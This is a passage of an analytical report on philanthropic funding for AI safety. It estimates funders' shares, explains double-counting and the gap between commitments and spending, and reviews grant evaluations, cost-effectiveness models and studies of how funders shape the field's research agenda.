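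2026: $1,000 million / $1,852 million = 54 per cent

The estimate of Coefficient's 2025 share is fairly reliable. The share was 69 per cent if Coefficient gave $351 million, the figure it reports for a narrower set of programmes, and 67 per cent if it gave only the $324 million in its main public list. Including Astralis would lower all of these shares a little, since it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025.

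Coefficient's share for 2026 is much less certain, because nearly all the figures are plans or estimates. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million, about 3 per cent of the total, comes from a finished list of recommendations. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was preparing in June, Longview and Macroscopic give the same as in 2025, and Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August, the total would be $1,482 million and Coefficient's share would be 67 per cent. In that case, the apparent fall in its share could be due entirely to which figures are used for 2025. But if the OpenAI Foundation gave $500 million and everyone else met their targets, Coefficient would supply less than half of the total.

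These shares also measure the money Coefficient's staff direct, some of which comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2026, some of Moskovitz's money appears in the rows for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

### Three totals for one funder

Even Coefficient's giving in 2025, which is over and partly public, has no single agreed figure.

| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
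| --- | --- |
| $324.3 million | 189 grants listed by its Navigating Transformative AI Fund |
| $409.3 million | The same grants, plus 43 worth $85.0 million listed by its Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund |
| $351 million | Its own total for technical AI safety, security and field-building |

The second fund pays for work on several kinds of catastrophe, so the $409.3 million that Manifund uses probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI. The $351 million is for a narrower category that doesn't mention AI policy, yet it is larger than the total of the first list. Either some field-building grants are in the second list, or at least $27 million of grants are missing from the first, or both. Manifund's figure could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody outside Coefficient can tell which.

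The public lists for 2026 were much further behind. On 1 November they included $287 million in grants from the two funds combined, less than the $352 million Coefficient had committed in August alone. The missing grants included $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. These add up to about as much as the main list's total for the year. Some of the missing grants may be listed later, and others may stay private.

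Coefficient also changes entries that are already public. In the second half of September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. The LTFF's public database is also missing about 123 of the fund's 823 grants, worth $4.9 million, although its figures for 2025 match the fund's other records exactly.

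The newest year in a grant database usually looks too low because some grants are entered late, and comparing it with more complete years can make funding seem to decline when it hasn't. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), Jacco Rubens first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. He had tried to allow for unfinished data, for instance by doubling GiveWell's grant total for the first half of 2025. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens added an estimate for the missing grants, along with several funders he had left out, and withdrew his conclusion.

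### Money that passes through several hands

Suppose Ana gives $100,000 to a pooled fund, the fund gives it to a training organisation, and the organisation gives it to a researcher. Ana, the fund and the organisation could each truthfully report giving $100,000. Adding up their reports would give $300,000, though the researcher received only $100,000.

The remedy is to count each dollar once, but analysts do this in different ways. About half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total and left them in the LTFF's. Doing the reverse would have given the same total for the field but a larger share for Open Philanthropy. Rubens also subtracted from Open Philanthropy's total the money it gave through GiveWell. An earlier analyst had instead removed every GiveWell grant to which Open Philanthropy had contributed, which removes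 too much if other donors paid for part of the grant.

The known overlaps in Manifund's table are small. AISTOF granted $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, the LTFF is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient is a major funder of BlueDot. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. Overlaps among the private donors whom Longview and Astralis advise could be larger, but there is no public list to check.

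### Promises and payments

Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, but grantees spend it over several years. Its $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and its $70 million for Redwood covers two. These grants add $138 million to the total commitments for 2026. If each group spends its grant evenly, the two grants will fund about $58 million of work in the first year.

The difference is largest when a funder is growing quickly. Suppose all of Coefficient's AI grants last three years, starting in the year it makes them. Using its own figures, its grantees would spend in 2026:

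($168 million + $351 million + $1,000 million) / 3 = $506 million

That is about half of what it would commit that year. Some grants last only a year, so the real figure is probably higher. Even so, a count like Farquhar's, which followed the work, would show a much smaller field than Manifund's table does. His method also avoids making a large grant look like a boom followed by a slump. McAleese's figures for Open Philanthropy fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, but a few large multi-year grants could easily cause a change of that size.

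Recipients' announcements raise the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that the safety research group FAR AI obtained in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding these commitments to the funders' own figures would count the money twice, and FAR AI may not spend all of it for years.

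The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

### What counts as AI safety

The definition of AI safety work can affect an estimate more than any of these errors. McAleese's estimates of how much universities contributed from their own sources ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high one includes other researchers whose work on reliable or understandable AI might also help with more powerful systems. He settled on about $1 million, plus $10 million that year from a US National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy had supplied a quarter of that programme's $20 million, so the government's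 spending included some philanthropic money.

It is also unclear how much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving counts as AI safety, and the sums are larger. Its resilience grants cover pandemic defences and the effects of chatbots on teenagers. If only half of its expected $250 million fits a stricter definition of AI safety, the field's total for 2026 falls by $125 million, which is more than either Macroscopic or Astralis is expected to give.

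Manifund's table leaves out companies' and governments' own spending. McAleese estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million on safety research in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. Open Philanthropy accounts for 57 per cent of that year's funding from the three philanthropic funders he counted, and 37 per cent when companies and universities are included.

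The same year, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, more than those three funders gave combined. McAleese's figure for companies is also out of date, because it was based on Anthropic having 164 employees, 10 to 40 of them working on safety, and the company now has 5,300. More recently, Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Coefficient's 72 per cent is its share of donations by the main philanthropic funders, and its share of all spending on AI safety must be much lower.

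### Which conclusions hold

Funding has clearly grown a great deal, from about $40 million in 2019 to $566 million in 2025. Even if the 2019 figure were twice as large and the 2025 figure half as large, funding would have more than tripled. AI has also become a bigger part of Coefficient's giving. It accounted for about 12 per cent of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2024, by McAleese's count, and roughly a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025. McAleese probably missed some AI grants, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

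Coefficient was just as clearly the largest philanthropic funder in 2025. Its lowest total, $324 million, is more than five times Longview's $60 million, and no plausible correction would bring any other close. This supports the worry that one organisation's mistakes could spread through the nonprofit part of the field, but it doesn't show that Coefficient pays for most AI safety research overall.

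Giving almost certainly rose in 2026 as well, but the figures don't show that it tripled, because Coefficient's commitments will fund work for years and several other funders may miss their targets. The order of the smaller funders is also uncertain. Macroscopic and Astralis both appear ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling and Astralis's is a target, while the fund has published its recommendations.

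No one can yet tell whether the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient. Finding out would require waiting until most of the 2026 grants are public, then recounting both years with the same definition and the same rule for multi-year grants.

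## Studies of what the grants achieved and how they shaped the field

Evaluators cannot count the catastrophes that an AI safety grant prevented, so they have looked for earlier signs of success, such as papers, videos and research careers.

### What became of 23 early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) reviews 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and rated the projects against expectations.

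| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which he found disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks. The rate appears slightly higher in his table, where the first two rows contain 48 per cent of the grants and 41 per cent of the money. If all six obscure projects succeeded, those figures would be 74 and 76 per cent. Sempere had at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some, he learned they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

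Sempere published only two of his individual verdicts, because a mistaken one could hurt a private person. One was on Robert Miles, who received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety. They had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents if Miles's other supporters got some of the credit. He rated the grant a success but acknowledged that its value depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. The other verdict was on a community centre for rationalists in Moscow, and it relied largely on the organiser's own report that $50,000 had kept it open until 2020.

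A success rate is a poor measure of hits-based giving, because most grants will fall in the bottom rows of the table even if the managers choose well. Sempere's more useful finding is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better than the others. A fund could back people who have first done the work unpaid, but it would then miss people who can't afford to work without pay.

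Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already carried out a review like his.

### Asking researchers what influenced them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in problems that affect the long-term future. It wanted to learn which programmes had drawn them to these problems and helped them do more good, so that it could make better grants. The survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people staff or their advisers already knew.

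*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose et al., 2021) was published in instalments, covering what had helped or hindered respondents, the part that effective altruist groups had played, and how respondents had first heard of the ideas. Open Philanthropy's staff mainly wanted to judge what organisations had done since mid-2017, so they tried to invite people whom those organisations had influenced recently. They acknowledged that many respondents had nonetheless been influenced earlier. Some of the respondents' praise was therefore for programmes as they had been years before.

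A survey of people already in the field also can't show whether a programme put them there. Suppose 1,000 students attend a workshop, 1,000 equally able students don't, and 50 from each group become researchers. The workshop made no difference, but half of the 100 researchers would have attended it, and many would sincerely say it changed their lives. To see that it had no effect, an evaluator would also have to survey the 1,900 students who didn't become researchers.

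Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked effective altruists more generally a similar question about their influences. They most often chose personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* used career stories to argue for more field-building, and personal contact came up in those stories too. A reader who runs online programmes was struck by how often someone had taken up the work after direct encouragement, usually at a workshop or other in-person event.

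Several programmes can claim credit for the same person, which is awkward for funders. If a student reads 80,000 Hours, attends a workshop and then takes a fellowship, all three organisations can report that they helped to produce a researcher, and their funders may together count three researchers instead of one.

### The price of a research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned cost-effectiveness models of programmes that bring people into the field, including several it had organised itself. The models measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research that would not otherwise have happened, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance.

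| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for research on AI that avoids seeking power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |

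By these figures, each year of research produced by the social event cost $35, but only because that cost leaves out the researchers' pay. At $150,000 a year each, employing them for that time would cost $22.5 million. The Center also could not expect 29,000 years of research from spending $1 million on 190 such events, because it would soon run out of new people to invite.

The two prizes cost similar amounts, but the hypothetical one appears 25 times as cost-effective. The modellers chose a topic for it that they considered more relevant. Someone who disagreed about that topic's relevance could reverse the ranking while agreeing with them about how prizes work.

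*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that most of its numbers were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which the modellers then adjusted to fit together. They hadn't discussed the numbers for the Atlas Fellowship, one of the student programmes, with its main organisers. One commenter couldn't work out how the model made a scientist ten times as productive as a doctoral student, because every ability setting in the published code was 1. The factor may have entered somewhere else, but few donors would have checked.

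A simpler model shows how such estimates work. It is based on a forum commenter's calculation for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. Suppose a camp costs $300,000 and has 50 participants.

- **Change in careers:** half of the participants go into AI safety research, and 30 per cent would have done so anyway. The camp therefore adds 20 per cent of 50, or 10 researchers, at $30,000 each.
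- **Value of a career:** each works for ten years. The model discounts every year by 20 per cent compared with the one before, because later research may come too late. Ten years then count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹, or about 4.5.
- **Type of work:** half become research engineers, whom this model ignores, so the average value is 2.25 years.
- **Result:** 10 × 2.25 / $0.3 million = 75 research years per $1 million.

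The commenter's first estimate, without the discount or the allowance for engineers, was 333. If the researchers needed three more years of training before starting, the adjusted estimate would roughly halve again, to 38.

The hardest number to estimate is how many participants would have become researchers without the camp:

| Would have become researchers anyway | Researchers the camp adds | Research years per $1 million |
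| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 150 |
| 30% | 10 | 75 |
| 40% | 5 | 38 |
| 48% | 1 | 7.5 |

In every row of the table, the organisers see 25 of their 50 participants working in AI safety, so they can't tell from their records whether a research year cost about $7,000 or $130,000. A selective programme is probably nearer the bottom of the table than its organisers think, because it admits people who were already determined to enter the field.

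### What a fair comparison would need

The best way to measure a program's effect on its participants is to choose at random among applicants of similar quality, then compare those accepted with those rejected. A funder that can't afford every applicant it likes would lose little by doing this for borderline cases.

Small programmes would learn little from choosing grantees by lottery. Suppose grantmaking.ai had drawn lots among the 91 projects its reviewers endorsed, funding 33 and leaving 58 unfunded. If 40 per cent of the funded applicants and 25 per cent of the others were working in AI safety two years later, the gap would be only about one and a half times its standard error, and chance could easily produce that. The organisers would need about four times as many projects to detect an effect of this size reliably. BlueDot makes more than enough rapid grants for such a test, but a $3,000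 grant is probably less likely to change a career than a $30,000 one, and detecting a smaller effect takes a larger sample.

Even a large trial would measure ordinary successes much better than rare ones. If most of the benefit comes from one grantee in several hundred, the result depends on which group that person is assigned to. Grantmakers who believe in hits-based giving would therefore have some justification for dismissing a disappointing trial. But they should then be equally cautious about citing a single hit, which Manifund did with Timaeus.

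Results also arrive slowly. A grantmaker who waits five years to see whether a student has become a good researcher will have chosen several more groups of students by then, and the field may have changed. This matters especially to donors who expect transformative AI within a few years, since they will have spent most of their money before they learn much from their first grants.

### Forecasts and automated evaluators

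FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has tried to estimate the effect of donations in advance. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains the method, which compares what would happen if a project received none, part or all of the money it asked for. It covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open for donations on 31 July 2026, each with a concrete outcome to forecast. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the outcome is a sitting parliamentarian signing a public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it is a leading company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation.

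Suppose the forecast for Transluce were 40 per cent with no donation and 46 per cent with $100,000. The gift would raise the chance by 6 percentage points, so the expected cost per adoption would be $100,000 / 0.06, or about $1.7 million. A donor could compare that with the cost of other ways to get better evaluations.

This approach at least makes the forecaster consider what would happen without the gift. In FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, a small donation towards an old proposal by Timaeus seems to do little, because Timaeus is now part of Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. But each project will receive only one amount of money, so people can eventually check only the forecast for that amount, and never the 6-point difference the donor was paying for. Forecasters also left out some projects that didn't suit the method, including the community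 space Mox and the podcast *Doom Debates*. Donors who relied on such forecasts would tend to neglect work whose results are hard to define.

Manifund has tried several methods on a smaller scale. In September 2025, its newsletter, *The Fox Says*, published an estimate by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTubers, as early work towards a "GiveWell for AI Safety". Video is a sensible place to start because view counts are public, but evaluators still have to guess how many viewers go on to do something useful, as Sempere did with Miles.

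*Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to research and score proposals on criteria staff choose, such as the leaders' expertise. Staff planned to test whether it could replicate their judgment. If it can, it will save them time but also copy their mistakes. Work on FundingBench, a later Manifund project, ran into a shortage of funding records, which led staff to build Trace. Without such records, an evaluator can't tell how much of a group's success to credit to any one grant.

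Some of Manifund's past grants can be judged by what they produced rather than by later fundraising. For example, a $190,000 regrant from Dan Hendrycks paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, computer security and similar subjects. Manifund reports that the questions became the standard test for "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model. It is easier to check whether researchers use the test than whether it has made a dangerous model safer.

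### Who evaluates the grantmakers

Most of these evaluators had a stake in the result. Open Philanthropy asked about organisations it funded, the Center for AI Safety assessed its own events, and Manifund was raising money for the programme it judged. Sempere set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. These stakes don't mean the numbers are dishonest, but an organisation is more likely to publish a flattering evaluation than an embarrassing one. Independent evaluators would also need funding, and the donors most interested in the field are often the ones whose grants they would examine.

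Giving What We Can, one of the few organisations that assess grantmakers from outside, found only one grantmaker ready for evaluation in 2026. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of its Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, by which time the fund should have made enough grants to judge, so the shortage doesn't seem to be mainly due to grantmakers avoiding scrutiny. Giving What We Can wouldn't rely on its earlier assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund, because the new fund has a different team and a somewhat different remit.

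Giving What We Can's caution is reasonable, but it means a fund's good record can expire before anyone knows what its grants achieved. It also accepts that perhaps none of the candidates is among the best places to give. If so, its researchers expect to choose grants themselves after consulting experts, and donors would need someone else to evaluate their choices.

### How money and ideas made a community

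Sociologists have also studied how a small group came to have so much influence over the way people think about AI. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying this in 2022, using the FTX Future Fund's grants to start identifying who worked on AI safety. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describes an "epistemic community" of people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this community forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

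They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and discovers the forums. The student takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and reads safety research from the forums in the evenings. Later the student notices that the same community is shaping what journalists, academics and governments think about AI.

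Donors pay for the career advice, the prizes and many of the salaries, while volunteers do much of the rest. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose findings go to journalists and policymakers. She objected that so many institutions had fallen so quickly for what she considered hype, but she didn't regard the use of think tanks and polling as an abuse, since other movements have done the same for years.

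She also criticised people in the community for posting research on forums without peer review and for building on each other's posts quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more balanced. It suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead its members to think too much alike. The paper proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. This would make it easier for outsiders to challenge claims, but it wouldn't change which questions get funded.

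Starting from the Future Fund's grants was a practical way to find people, but it tends to make money look important because everyone on the list had received some. Ahmed told Overthink that the ideas wouldn't have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. She also pointed out that ChatGPT had suddenly alarmed people who used to be sceptical. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. By the time AI risk was regularly in the news, the Future Fund no longer existed, and most of its early money had gone to other causes. Philanthropy probably mattered more by ensuring that organisations were ready to answer when journalists and ministers started calling.

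Her example of the US National Science Foundation is more convincing. Open Philanthropy shared the cost of a programme there, which helped to direct public money worth three times its own contribution towards topics it cared about.

A LessWrong post linking to the paper drew three comments. One reader couldn't find the paper's main finding in the introduction, and the other two comments were about formatting and who had posted the link. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, was a more useful response, though an indirect one. It found work on a wide range of risks and disputed the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential ones. Ahmed and colleagues were describing a community that often publishes outside journals, so the two accounts can both be right about different groups of people.

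People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that it includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, and argue that many researchers and organisations in the field don't talk as if they believe this. Effective altruist donors pay for only part of the large field this view describes, but they have paid for most of the nonprofit work that fits a narrower definition.

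### Do funders set the research agenda?

Ahmed's follow-up study may reveal more about individual choices. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk in which she would present early findings from interviews. For now, the evidence that funders decide what researchers study is mostly that funders and researchers agree, which could have other explanations.

The ideas behind AI safety came before the funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Good's argument about self-improving machines followed five years later, and Yudkowsky's posts persuaded Tallinn to become a donor. In these cases the ideas attracted donors, though donors could still decide which of the ideas grew.

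Shared training may also explain patterns attributed to donors. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field prefers research to building organisations because the people who started effective altruism and the rationalist community were mostly academics and individual technical workers. Such people admire a brilliant paper more than a well-run company, regardless of who funds them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly keep to their own field. The paper describes effective altruism as a strong influence on safety research, but the two groups studied different subjects and publish in different places, so they might have separated even without donors.

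Training depends on funding. Pranjal Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, catalogued the projects offered by MATS and three other training programmes, treating each project as a judgement about what the next researchers should learn. Mentors propose many of these projects, but donors decide which programmes can pay for mentors and students. The community also influences funders, because they hire from it. One critic counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the teams that make AI safety grants, and thought this explained why they fund so much research and so little lobbying.

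Researchers may also agree with funders because both have considered the arguments and reached the same conclusion. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to draw out independent views by asking safety researchers to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others, but people can't easily tell which of their opinions they would have held in a different job.

Funding can also produce sincere agreement among researchers. Suppose 50 researchers favour approach A and 50 favour approach B. Each year a funder renews 80 per cent of the grants for A and 40 per cent of those for B, and anyone who loses a grant leaves.

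| | Favour A | Favour B | Share favouring A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| After two years | 32 | 8 | 80% |

An interviewer who arrived after two years would find that four in five researchers sincerely agreed with the funder, though none had changed their mind. The funder may have been right about A, in which case the field has improved. Interviews alone can't show whether the funder was right, because the people who would have disagreed are no longer there to ask.

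Good Ventures, the largest funder, stopped paying for work on digital minds in June 2024. Rob Long's Eleos AI found other funders, including Macroscopic and Longview, and carried out the first welfare evaluation that an AI company had officially commissioned. This suggests that the largest funder does not set the agenda alone and that a topic can survive without its support, at least when other donors are interested. Campaigns for a pause in AI development have had fewer such donors, and PauseAI US has remained small.

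One case can't show how common this is. A researcher could use Trace to find groups that lost a major funder for reasons unrelated to their work, as FTX's grantees did, and check whether their publications then moved towards the remaining funders' preferred topics more than those of similar groups that kept their funding. Such a shift would be much stronger evidence of agenda-setting than a survey of what people in the field believe.
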